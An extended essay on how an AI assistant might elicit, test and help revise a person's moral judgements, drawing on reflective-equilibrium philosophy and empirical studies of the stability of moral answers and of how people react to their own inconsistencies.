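It is also puzzling why an informed response should have more authority than an ordinary one. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's responses, information helps people detect them, as good light helps someone read a gauge. But a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that theorists who appeal to idealised responses usually think these responses make something good or give someone a reason, rather than track independent facts. They then have to explain why an informed response can do this and an uninformed one can't.

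Lenman suggests part of an answer when he writes that nearly everyone wants to live in ways they can endorse on reflection, though he adds that rationality does not require them to want this. If the principal wants it, her informed revisions have authority because she wants her views to be informed. The assistant can ask her whether she wants this.

### Discovered and constructed preferences

All this assumes that there is a definite answer to what the principal would think under better conditions. Economists and psychologists have argued about a similar assumption. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott defended the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but act impulsively at first, and that their choices come to match those preferences with practice, feedback and incentives to take care. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed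 evidence in *The Construction of Preference* that people often build their preferences as they answer, so the form of the question affects the answer.

If Plott's account holds for moral views, the principal's first answer about the retailer was a mistake due to inexperience, and further questions should correct it. If Slovic's account holds instead, the questions may have produced her view.

Plott's account depends on feedback. Someone who buys a wine they dislike finds out when they drink it. A mistaken verdict about the retailer's £50 brings no comparable feedback, though the principal might feel uneasy or a friend might show mild disapproval. So even if shoppers discover their preferences, we have less reason to expect people to discover their moral views about situations they rarely meet.

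The two accounts can each be right about different questions. A person who says that killing is never permissible, and then allows it in self-defence when asked, probably had a settled view and stated it carelessly. People are more likely to construct a view about a £40,000 banking error, because most have never had to think about one.

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that removing all of a person's reasoning errors may not reveal stable preferences. They were criticising the many behavioural economists who treat the effects of irrelevant context on choices as errors and try to recover the preferences an error-free person would have. Infante and his colleagues argue that this approach pictures a human being as an inner rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, a cafeteria customer's choice between cake and fruit depends on how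 the cafeteria displays them. Even perfect information, attention and powers of reasoning would not determine which he wants, so his wants might still depend on the display.

The customer can want cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday without making a mistake by his own standards, because these are tastes. The principal is making moral judgments, so she does make a mistake by her own standards if she accepts that the two refunds are alike but judges them differently. An inner rational agent, if she had one, could tell her that something must change, but not which verdict. She would have to decide by how strongly she holds each verdict at the time, which the assistant's questions can affect.

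### How the order of questions can decide the result

Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe reflective equilibrium as path-dependent, because the result depends on a person's starting points and the choices they make along the way. A constructed example shows how the assistant's choice of order can matter too.

The principal judges three mistaken refunds of £50. Case A is the small shop, case B is a family-run franchise with a famous brand, and case C is the large retailer. She thinks keeping the money would be wrong in A (confidence 0.70) and permissible in B (0.60) and C (0.65). She also accepts the similarity claim for all three.

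The assistant shows her two cases at a time. If her verdicts conflict, she changes the one she is less confident in to match the other, and then holds both with the confidence she had in the stronger one. If they agree, she is reassured, and her confidence in both rises to 0.75.

| | A: small shop | B: franchise | C: retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting verdicts | wrong, 0.70 | permissible, 0.60 | permissible, 0.65 |
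| **A and B first** | wrong, 0.70 | wrong, 0.70 | permissible, 0.65 |
| then B and C | wrong, 0.70 | wrong, 0.70 | wrong, 0.70 |
| **B and C first** | wrong, 0.70 | permissible, 0.75 | permissible, 0.75 |
| then A and B | permissible, 0.75 | permissible, 0.75 | permissible, 0.75 |

If the assistant starts with A and B, her verdict on the small shop, held at 0.70, overrides her verdict on the franchise, held at 0.60. The franchise verdict becomes "wrong" at 0.70 and then overrides her verdict on the retailer, held at 0.65. If the assistant starts with B and C, the two permissive verdicts strengthen each other to 0.75, which is enough to override the small shop verdict at 0.70. Repeating the comparisons until nothing changes doesn't alter the verdicts, and her confidence settles at 0.75 in both sequences. She ends up equally consistent either way, but with opposite verdicts on every case.

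The outcome depends on which pair comes first. Starting with A and C also ends with all three wrong, so an assistant that picked the first pair at random would get that result two times out of three.

The effect arises because agreement raises her confidence. If agreement raised it only to below 0.70, her verdict on the small shop would win in every order. Whether the increase is reasonable depends on where her verdicts on B and C come from. If each of her three verdicts rests on separate grounds, her confidence can be treated as a probability, and either answer was equally likely beforehand, then the odds in favour of keeping the money are (0.60/0.40) × (0.65/0.35), or about 2.79, and the odds against are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. Together they make it about 54% likely that keeping the money is permissible. But if her verdicts on B and C both come from the single thought that a famous brand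 can afford it, she has counted that thought twice. Her confidence shouldn't have risen, and her verdict on the small shop should win.

The assistant can reduce the problem by showing all three cases together, although it still chooses which three to show and which to put first. Experiments have found that order also affects real people's moral verdicts, though people don't follow rules this tidy.

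### Coherent views that start from errors

Both of the principal's possible end points are coherent, so coherence alone can't show that either is right. Richard Brandt made this objection to reflective equilibrium in 1979, arguing that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be fiction, and that the starting beliefs must be credible "for some reason other than their coherence". Peter Singer had already suggested that our judgements about particular cases may well come from discarded religions, warped views of sex or customs that once helped groups survive. He proposed setting these judgements aside and starting again from moral axioms as close to self-evident as we can find.

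Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave an extreme version of the objection in 2010. They imagined someone who starts with the considered judgement that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. This person might follow the method faultlessly and still believe it at the end. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give a more ordinary example. Someone prefers one job candidate to another out of prejudice but doesn't believe that they are prejudiced, and the preference fits everything else they think.

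Yuri Cath replied to Kelly and McGrath that a single perverse judgement would clash with the person's other beliefs, and the person would give it up. They would keep it only if they also held many other bad moral judgements, and probably false background theories. Cath thinks such a person would be badly wrong but not obviously unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to a scientist who is committed to creationism and reaches absurd findings by following scientific procedure. We wouldn't usually blame the procedure for those findings.

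These replies defend the method better than they defend its results. Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede more to Brandt, accepting that considered judgements need some credibility of their own, which coherence can then increase. In the refund example, likewise, agreement between B and C adds support only if each verdict already had some.

Against Singer, they argue that abstract principles can seem true on reflection and still lead to abhorrent conclusions. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds that no one can choose between moral theories without relying on judgement somewhere. Even an axiom has to seem self-evident to someone, which is also a judgement. Scanlon likewise denies that we can single out any class of judgements as justified before we start.

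How much the objection matters to an assistant depends on its task. Lenman quotes Bernard Williams, who held that when people are working out an ethical life for themselves, their intuitions must be their own but needn't be correct in some ultimate sense. An assistant that describes the prejudiced employer's views should include the prejudice, because leaving it out would make the description false. But that doesn't oblige the assistant to help the employer act on it, just as a secretary may know which applications the employer wants discarded and still refuse to discard them.

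The assistant can also appeal to the employer's own standards. The employer thinks they are unprejudiced, so they should care that they rated two identical applications differently. If they revise a rating after the assistant points this out, they do it for a reason they already accept.

### Five tests for a view that was already there

A view is latent if the principal already held it and constructed if the questions produced it. The assistant can't observe the difference directly, but it can look for five signs that a view was latent.

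1. **The result is the same in any order.** The principal can't forget the first pair she saw, so the assistant needs a second set of similar cases, such as mistaken payments from a bakery, a hotel and an airline, to show in a different sequence. If the outcome follows the sequence, the questions have probably shaped it.
2. **The view persists.** The assistant asks again after some weeks, preferably with changed details so that she can't just repeat what she remembers saying.
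3. **The view transfers to new cases.** If she now believes that money belongs to the payer whatever the payer's size, she should say the same about a government department, without any prompting about the shop.
4. **She endorses the view after learning how it came about.** The assistant might tell her, "You compared the retailer with the small shop first. If you had started with the franchise, you might have decided to keep the money. Do you still think you should return it?"
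5. **Different questioners get the same result.** A friend who would keep the £50 and an assistant that would return it should hear the same answer from her.

Lenman illustrates the test about origins with two examples. We probably care about children in large part because we are mammals, who raise a few young with great care. Learning this needn't make anyone care less. But if you felt oddly disturbed that a friend often cycles to work, and then learned that a hypnotist had made you feel disgust at the word "often", you would surely stop trusting the feeling. Every judgement has causes, so the assistant should ask whether the person still stands by her judgement once she knows what caused it.

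The assistant should also check what she means by endorsing an answer. Eggleston argues that a moral theory can approve of someone's having an intuition without implying that the intuition is true. Similarly, the principal may be glad to be someone who always returns money, because it keeps her honest in bigger matters, and still think that the retailer has no real claim to the £50. If the assistant asked only "Are you happy with this answer?", it would not learn whether she thinks the answer is true.

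A view that passes all five tests may still be new. Suppose her confidence about the small shop had been 0.80 instead of 0.70. The other two verdicts never get above 0.75 by supporting each other, so every sequence that includes the small shop ends with her returning all three refunds. Yet at first she thought she could keep two of them. The result was predictable from her starting verdicts, but that doesn't mean she already believed it. A moral conversion could pass the other tests too, since a convert may hold the new view for decades, apply it widely, defend it to anyone who asks, and know exactly which book caused it.

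Passing a test is evidence that a view was latent, because latent views are more likely to pass than constructed ones. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of latent views pass a test and 40% of constructed views do. A pass then doubles the odds that the view was latent, so even odds become two to one. Five passes would give odds of 32 to one if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because a good memory and a wish to seem consistent may be enough for someone to do well on several of them. Failing a test doesn't prove that a person had no view, because a clumsy questioner can confuse her about something she has believed for years.

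### Why a constructed view can still have authority

People often form a view only when someone asks them a question. A juror has no opinion about the defendant before the trial, and we don't trust the verdict less because of that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this in reflective equilibrium, where a principle may apply to questions a person hadn't judged before, and the person is free to form new judgements about them.

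The authority of a revised view depends largely on how the person formed it. Lenman imagines Ian, who at 13 enjoys bullying a smaller boy called Mark. Two years later Ian has stopped and is ashamed of himself. He used to notice whether Mark's reactions were funny, and now he notices Mark's distress. His view that bullying is wrong may be entirely new, rather than something he secretly believed at 13. It has more authority than his old view because he came to it by paying attention to what he was doing to Mark. Lenman contrasts this kind of change with trial by combat, which settles a dispute by who fights better and so ignores everything relevant to it.

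Similar conditions could give authority to the principal's new view about the retailer. She should know the relevant facts, understand how the assistant's questions led her there, and have had a real chance to decide otherwise. Her view could have authority even in the path-dependent example, where her answer depended on which pair the assistant happened to show first. If the assistant shows her both sequences and both results, and she then decides to return the money, her decision no longer depends on that order. She might reasonably have decided the other way, but Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views can be equally justified.

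An assistant can act on a decision like that, but should be slower to apply it to new cases than it would be with a view she has held for years. If she made up her mind only last Tuesday about a retailer's £50, the assistant has little basis for guessing what she thinks about a bank's £40,000. It also shouldn't tell her that she had held her new view all along.

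## How often people change their moral answers when simply asked again

The principal changed her answer about the retailer's £50 after the assistant showed her a conflict, but she might have changed it anyway. People often answer a moral question differently a few days later, even though nobody has argued with them or told them anything new. If the change is only answer noise, it can be mistaken for a considered revision. Noise can also make two verdicts seem to conflict when the person's views of the two cases are consistent.

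### The same dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing one person's death. The participants, most of them British, rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They rated the same acts again 6 to 8 days later, and a third time after another 6 to 8 days. The researchers changed the characters' names after the first round to make the stories harder to recognise. They analysed answers from 288 participants for the first two rounds and 241 for the third.

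About half of the ratings changed between the first two rounds, but many of the changes were small. A more useful measure is the share of people who crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. On average, 14% did so on a given dilemma, ranging from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Their ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of them weren't just making small changes near the midpoint. About 11% more moved onto or off the midpoint. Between the second and third rounds, 12% crossed it.

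About 54% of participants reversed their verdict on at least one of the six dilemmas, and most of them did so on only one or two. An assistant therefore can't deal with these reversals by spotting a few erratic people.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), a Duke University thesis, found that judgements about sacrificial dilemmas, strange as those dilemmas are, were about as stable as answers to two general moral questionnaires. Neither study covers anything like a mistaken refund, though, and people might be steadier about such ordinary matters. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that their results may not carry over to questions of honesty or to less serious harms.

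### Choosing between kidney patients

Asking someone a question twice can show that their answer changed, but not which answer they usually give. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) therefore had people take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The same six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the details to make the repeats harder to notice.

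The researchers intended three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to divide people. In one of the divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. About 63% of the answers favoured the first patient.

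The researchers measured how often each person gave their own more frequent answer. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people analysed, participants gave that answer about 99% of the time for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the divisive ones. Only five people answered all six pairs the same way every time. The 19 people in the smaller experiment were somewhat more consistent.

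These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 14% for sacrificial dilemmas, which is the share of people who switched between two particular occasions. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average for the divisive pairs is lower, roughly a fifth, because some participants were much more consistent than others.

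*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, used eight patient details and up to five sessions. It had 1,410 participants, but its results come from the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If the people who dropped out or failed the attention checks changed their answers more often, the range for the whole group is higher.

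### Close calls produce most of the changes

The evidence suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the changes. On the divisive pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one pair. Misclicks don't explain much either, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

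The difficulty of the choice predicted changes better. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each detail, such as years of life gained, and added up the weights to get a score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the more often the participant's answer changed. However, the researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so changing answers would itself tend to bring the scores closer together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs they did not repeat, and close scores still predicted changes. People who considered more details also changed their answers more often, as did people who took longer to answer, though to a lesser degree.

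Both teams used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn such scores into probabilities. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the scores of patients A and B, and *P* is the probability that the person chooses A, then

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *s*(A) − *s*(B).

When the scores differ by 4, she chooses A about 98% of the time, and two of her answers differ about 4% of the time. When they differ by 2, she chooses A 88% of the time, and two answers differ 21% of the time. When the scores are equal, she chooses each option half the time, and two answers differ half the time. Her priorities stay the same in all three cases, so she can change her answer often without changing her view.

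Keswani and colleagues argue that changes in people's answers are more than random noise, because they are more common on difficult questions and when people deliberate longer. That seems only half right. Their results show that the changes follow a pattern, but the model they used to measure difficulty already predicts more changes on close calls, even for a person with fixed priorities.

This is a problem for an assistant, which has little reason to ask about easy cases. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but a single answer is also least reliable in those cases. Some participants may also have been indifferent between two patients, and could then pick a different one each time without being inconsistent. An assistant should therefore let people answer "too close to call".

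### Telling noise from a change of mind

Some people who changed their answers may have thought about the question during the week and found a good reason to change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this in three ways.

The researchers first checked whether the changes lasted, which was also one of the five tests for a latent view. If someone changed a verdict for a reason, they should usually still hold the new verdict a week later. But between the second and third rounds, the odds of reversing were about five times as high for people who had already reversed on the same dilemma as for people who hadn't.

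Noise would produce this kind of pattern. When a person's two answers differ by accident, the one that doesn't reflect her usual view is equally likely to be the first or the second. If it was the second, she will usually return to her original answer in the next round. So about half of the people who reversed by accident should reverse again. A rough conversion of the published odds, which ignores the researchers' adjustments for differences between people and between dilemmas, suggests that about a third did, compared with 9% of those who hadn't reversed before. If that is about right, noise explains much of the change, but some changes of mind may have lasted.

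The researchers also tested whether reflective people changed their answers more often, as they would if reflection caused the changes. Openness to contrary evidence made no clear difference. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking reversed their answers slightly more often, and people who did well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers reversed theirs slightly less often. The scale for enjoying hard thinking was unreliable, so this test is only weak evidence about whether reflection caused the changes.

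Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone between rounds. Nearly half had, and 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. Those people accounted for about 19% of the reversals, hardly more than their share of the sample. The researchers acknowledge that people are often wrong about why their judgements changed, but all three tests give little support to the idea that reasons caused most of the changes.

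Keswani and colleagues approached the problem differently. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and checked whether the models made the same predictions. They then divided people by whether their answers to the repeated pairs were steady and whether their models were:

| | Steady models | Changing models |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
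| **Unsteady answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady models seem to have had fixed priorities and some randomness in their answers. The 153 in the bottom right changed how much weight they gave to different details from session to session, perhaps because they were rethinking the problem or answering haphazardly. Many of the people with steady answers relied more and more on the detail that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about.

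The researchers think an AI system should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those due to fatigue. But they conclude that choices alone can't show why a person changed. The models also make people's answers look more changeable than they are. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed one fixed rule, models of the same person from different sessions agreed only 88% to 89% of the time. The figure for real participants was about 80%, so a large part of the disagreement would have appeared even if they had been perfectly consistent. Models of two different people agreed almost as often, at about 74%.

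Events outside a study can also change people's answers. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports on a survey that asked Americans in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. The second time, 41% chose a different one of the four possible answers. The financial crisis came in between, so some of them probably had good reason to change, but the figure doesn't show how many.

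### What happens when people explain their choices

One way to learn why people change their moral answers is to hear their reasoning as they decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about who should get a kidney. They asked which facts about a patient mattered, then presented pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from the ten-session study, because participants in that study had often changed their answers to those pairs.

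Four of the 20 changed their opinion about whether some fact was relevant. Two did so when the interviewer asked for their reasons for or against considering a patient's dependents. Another had said that the hours a patient could work should not count, but when comparing two patients began to treat working hours as a sign of how good life would be after the transplant. This person noticed the change, adding "even though I said that shouldn't matter".

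These changes look more like reconsideration than noise, since the participants' own reasoning led to them. They also affect more than one verdict. For example, someone who decides that working hours matter can no longer accept the similarity claim for two patients who differ only in their working hours. But the researchers did not interview people again later, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted.

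Asking for reasons changed some people's views, even though the interviewers hadn't set out to challenge anyone. An assistant that asks the principal to explain each answer may therefore help create the views it is meant to record. To measure noise in the answers, it should first repeat the question without asking why.

### Steady answers can still be wrong

Stability doesn't show that an answer is correct, or even that the person would accept it after thinking carefully. A participant who always counted a patient's past crimes against them would get a perfect score for stability, whether or not crimes should matter. If the principal misread a case the same way every time, her answers would agree without expressing her view of it.

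A person's usual answer is also not always the better one. Participants in the kidney study took longer to give their unusual answers, and some of those answers may have come from the one session in which they really thought about the pair. If the principal says four times that she may keep the retailer's money and once, after a long pause, that she must return it, the assistant should ask about the pause before accepting her more frequent answer.

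### How many apparent conflicts are false alarms

Even modest noise produces many apparent conflicts. Suppose that the principal has a settled verdict on each of two cases, but each of her answers misreports it with probability *p*. If her verdicts on the two cases match, her answers will conflict when she misreports exactly one of them. The probability of this is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

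At *p* = 0.1, that is 18%. If her verdicts really conflict, her answers will conflict too when she reports both correctly or misreports both, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

Now suppose the assistant checks 1,000 pairs of cases, of which 200 (20%) truly conflict. It will see a conflict in 164 of those 200 and in 144 of the 800 pairs that don't conflict. Only about 53% of the conflicts it sees are real, so if it confronted her with all of them, almost half the time it would be asking her to resolve a conflict that didn't exist.

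The assistant can do better by asking both questions again on another day. The table shows the results if it raises only conflicts that appear in both rounds. In the last row, the conflict must also point the same way each time. If she is strict about the small shop and lenient about the retailer in one round, and the reverse in the next, her answers conflict both times, but probably because of noise.

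| When the assistant raises a conflict | Real conflicts raised, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 800 | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 164 | 144 | 53% |
| If it appears in both rounds | 134 | 26 | 84% |
| If it appears in both rounds and points the same way | 131 | 13 | 91% |

Adding the second round makes the assistant miss about a third of the real conflicts, up from 18%. That hardly matters for a £50 refund, but before moving £40,000 the assistant could ask a third time if the first two rounds disagree.

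The calculation assumes that every answer is a plain yes or no, that the error rate is the same for every case, and that the principal is right to regard the cases as alike. The 20% share of pairs that truly conflict is made up. If it were 5%, only 19% of the conflicts in a single round would be real. The 10% error rate is more realistic for hard cases. Under the same assumptions, the 14% reversal rate for sacrificial dilemmas implies an error rate of about 8%, and the 20% rate for the least stable dilemma implies about 11%. For easy cases, an error rate of 1% is closer to the kidney results. At that rate, about 93% of the conflicts in one round would be real, and the assistant could skip the second round.

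The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is the assumption most likely to fail. The principal may remember what she said and repeat it. If she does this for both answers half of the time, only about 64% of the conflicts that appear in both rounds are real, instead of 84%. Earlier questions can also influence later ones. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, asked 179 people repeatedly about sacrificing someone on a bridge while the number of lives saved rose and fell. Most stayed consistent, but about a quarter either switched at some threshold or gave answers that depended on whether the number had been rising or falling. Having a threshold is sensible, but the influence of direction means that asking again doesn't always provide independent evidence.

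An assistant should therefore ask again before it points out a conflict between someone's answers. It should wait at least several days, vary the details and the order, and avoid mentioning the earlier answers. (Researchers testing whether confrontation changes minds similarly need a control group that judges the cases twice without being confronted.) If the principal now gives matching verdicts on the two refunds, the assistant can record that she wavered without asking her to defend the difference, which could lead her to invent a reason for what was only a slip.

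## Experiments in which people reconsider conflicting verdicts

In a few experiments, researchers have shown people two of their own conflicting verdicts and let them revise their answers. This tests how people respond to the conflict, whereas asking a question twice only shows how much their answers vary when left alone. One of the experiments closely resembles what the assistant did with the two refunds.

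### Judging the same pairs twice

*Fallible but improvable*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes a pilot, an exploratory study and a larger experiment with 1,313 people, who judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers regarded the two cases in each pair as morally equivalent, so they expected anyone who treats like cases alike to give both the same rating.

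Participants then judged the cases again in one of three ways. One group saw them on separate screens, as before (separate evaluation). A second group saw both cases of a pair on one screen (joint evaluation). The third group also saw the pairs on one screen, after the researchers had shown them their own first answers and asked whether those answers were consistent.

In the first round, people rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. The table shows what happened to those pairs in the second round, followed by the scores for all pairs.

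| | Separate screens | One screen | One screen, after the consistency question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different ratings in round one | 61% | 60% | 63% |
| Of these: difference gone in round two | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| difference smaller | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| difference unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| difference larger | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Average inconsistency score, round one | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
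| Average inconsistency score, round two | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction in score | 23% | 38% | 48% |

The researchers calculated a person's inconsistency score by adding up the differences between her two ratings in each of the five pairs. If she rates the small shop 6 ("she must return it") and the retailer 2, that pair adds 4 to her score. Scores can range from 0 to 25, so the average of about 5 is fairly low. Most of the inconsistencies were small, and the pairs that differed at all did so by about 1.7 points on average. Someone who rates one case 5 and the other 6 counts as inconsistent in this experiment, though most people would say she has given the same verdict twice.

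### How much of the improvement is luck

Regression to the mean may explain much of the 38% in the first column, which would make it weaker evidence that people put their views in order even without seeing the cases together. When researchers select results for being unusual and then measure again, the new results tend to be more ordinary, because chance helped make the first ones unusual. Pairs with different ratings are selected in this way, and some of them differ because of noise in people's answers.

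An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all participants think both cases in every pair deserve a 4, but they answer 4 only half the time and 3 or 5 a quarter of the time each. Their two ratings then match 37.5% of the time, so 62.5% of the pairs look inconsistent in round one. In round two, 37.5% of those pairs match by chance and seem to have become consistent, although nobody has reconsidered anything. In the real group that saw separate screens both times, the corresponding figures were 61% and 38%.

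But luck can also make matching pairs inconsistent. In the example, 62.5% of the pairs that matched in round one no longer match in round two, and the average score for everybody is 3.75 both times. Regression to the mean lowers the average for pairs selected for being inconsistent, but not the average for all pairs. In the experiment, the average for all pairs fell in every group, even among people who saw separate screens, where it went from 5.11 to 3.68.

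So something other than constant noise affected the score, and people may have reconsidered their views. But the noise may also have shrunk, because by the second round participants knew the stories and were used to the scale. The score counts every point of random variation as inconsistency, so steadier answers lower it even if no one's view has changed.

The comparison between groups is more informative because the first two groups began with almost the same score, so luck and practice should have helped them about equally. Yet the average reduction was 15 percentage points larger for people who saw the cases together. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, and a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (*p* < .001). The difference is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

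Some of this difference may still have little to do with morality. When two cases are on one screen, participants can easily use the scale the same way for both. A participant who thinks both acts are clearly wrong can see that she rated one 5 and the other 6, and make the ratings match. To separate these adjustments from changes of verdict, the researchers could count only pairs in which one rating falls on the "wrong" side of the midpoint and the other on the "permissible" side.

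### Asking people whether they were consistent

The third group, which had the most explicit treatment, had an average reduction ten points larger than the second group's. This difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = .069), so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra question helps.

The ten points also depend on how the researchers averaged. They seem to have averaged each person's percentage reduction, which gives a lot of weight to people who started with low scores. Someone who goes from 1 to 3 has a reduction of minus 200%, and someone who goes from 10 to 5 has one of 50%. Their mean is minus 75%, although their combined score fell from 11 to 8. Comparing the average scores before and after instead gives reductions of 28%, 42% and 46%. The advantage of seeing the cases together remains, but the extra question adds only about five points. The table also shows that people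 removed about the same share of their inconsistencies without the question (52%) as with it (51%).

People who admitted that their answers were inconsistent tended more strongly to bring them closer together. But some admitted the inconsistency and changed nothing, while others made their answers more consistent without admitting to any. The researchers conclude that openly recognizing an inconsistency is neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing it.

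In the refund case, the principal could fall into either group. She might agree that her two answers clash but still be unable to give up either. Or she might insist that they are consistent, then reread the retailer case, notice for the first time that the money belongs to someone, and change her answer. An assistant therefore learns less than it might expect by asking whether she thinks her answers are consistent, and it has to ask for her verdict again to find out whether it has changed.

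### Seeing the conflict in someone else's answers

The consistency question may have added little because people are poor at reviewing their own answers. Luptakova and colleagues asked participants to look for inconsistency in moral judgements and found that they recognised it more readily in other people's judgements than in their own. In the first experiment, the same was true of non-moral judgements, so the problem isn't specific to ethics.

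Their second experiment repeated the finding and tested three explanations.

The first was motivated reasoning, in which people go easy on their own answers because they would rather think of themselves as consistent. Psychologists often assume that this tendency weakens when people have to account for their judgements to someone. The researchers varied how accountable participants were, and it made no difference. This counts against motivated reasoning only if accountability weakens it, which is doubtful. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports five preregistered studies of the tendency to judge someone's character more favourably when one benefits from that person's actions. Several of the studies made participants accountable in some way, but there was no consistent evidence that this reduced the bias. Accountability won't stop someone from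 going easy on herself if she doesn't realise she is doing it.

The second explanation was that participants put more effort into other people's answers. They did spend significantly more time on those than on their own, but the extra time accounted for only a small part of the difference.

The third explanation was that people have limited insight into other people's reasoning. The principal knows why she is lenient towards large retailers, but a stranger who sees only her two answers doesn't, and may call them inconsistent. The researchers expected people with little insight to be less confident when they assessed someone else's consistency, but the results didn't support this explanation. Confidence is an imperfect measure of insight, however, because people can be quite sure that a stranger has contradicted himself when it hasn't occurred to them that he might have a reason.

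An outside questioner can help if people overlook real conflicts in their own answers. But the questioner may instead see a conflict where there is none, because the person has an unspoken reason for answering differently. The experiments make this second explanation less likely but don't rule it out, so an assistant, which is always an outsider, could make the same mistake.

According to the London School of Economics news item *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers see a reason to ask others to scrutinise our moral views, even when we care only about the consistency of our own beliefs. They don't conclude that people should simply become more self-critical.

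### When joint evaluation removes a distinction

The pairs in *Fallible but improvable* were supposed to be equivalent, so a smaller difference between the ratings looked like progress. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the cases in some other pairs are alike. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018) studied how people reconcile conflicting intuitions about one such pair.

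Both cases involve a runaway boxcar. In the "divert" case it is heading for three workmen, and you can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. In the "drop" case it is heading for five, and the switch opens a trapdoor under a large man on a platform above the track. He falls in front of the boxcar and dies, but his body slows it enough for the five to escape.

People can draw on three principles. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall outcome, supports flipping either switch. The action principle forbids actively causing harm, so it rules out both. The intention principle, which philosophers usually call the doctrine of double effect, forbids using a person's death as a means but permits a death that is only a side effect. Only the intention principle allows diverting and forbids dropping, which is how most people respond when they see one case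 at a time.

In the first experiment, with 300 people, one group saw only the divert case, and 75.5% said they would flip the switch. A second group saw only the drop case, and 41% said they would flip it. A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to flip at most one switch. In this group, 45% chose to drop the man, 18% to divert the boxcar and 37% to do nothing.

The fall from 75.5% to 18% is larger than the change in people's views. On its own, diverting the boxcar saves three people, but one person dies. In the combined case, diverting it also means giving up the chance to save five others. A person who approves of both actions will naturally pick the one that saves more lives, without having changed her mind about either.

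A fairer comparison starts with what the third group would have chosen if joint evaluation had not changed anyone's views. Suppose that everyone willing to drop the man is also willing to divert the boxcar, and would choose to drop him if they could do only one. Then 41% would drop the man, 34.5% (75.5% minus 41%) would divert the boxcar, and the remaining 24.5% would do nothing.

| | Expected if views stay the same | Actual choices |
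|---|---|---|
| Drop the man, save five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar, save three | 34.5% | 18% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37% |

Support for diverting is still only about half the expected level. Most of the others who were expected to divert seem to have chosen to do nothing, and only a few dropped the man. These numbers are rough because each group contained different people. But the same calculation gives a similar result for both versions of the second experiment, in which the researchers asked some participants what they would do and others what they should do.

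In a follow-up question in that experiment, people who had faced both emergencies learned that the option they had chosen was no longer available and had to choose again. Of the 62 people who had first preferred to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. Most of them therefore chose to save the larger number, although one might have expected people who object to causing harm to choose the death that nobody intends.

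In the third experiment, participants rated how moral each action was. People who saw only one case rated diverting 6.0 and dropping 5.0 on a ten-point scale. People who compared the two rated dropping slightly more moral, by less than half a point on a scale from −5 to 5. The reversal is small but real, because doing nothing was not among the options.

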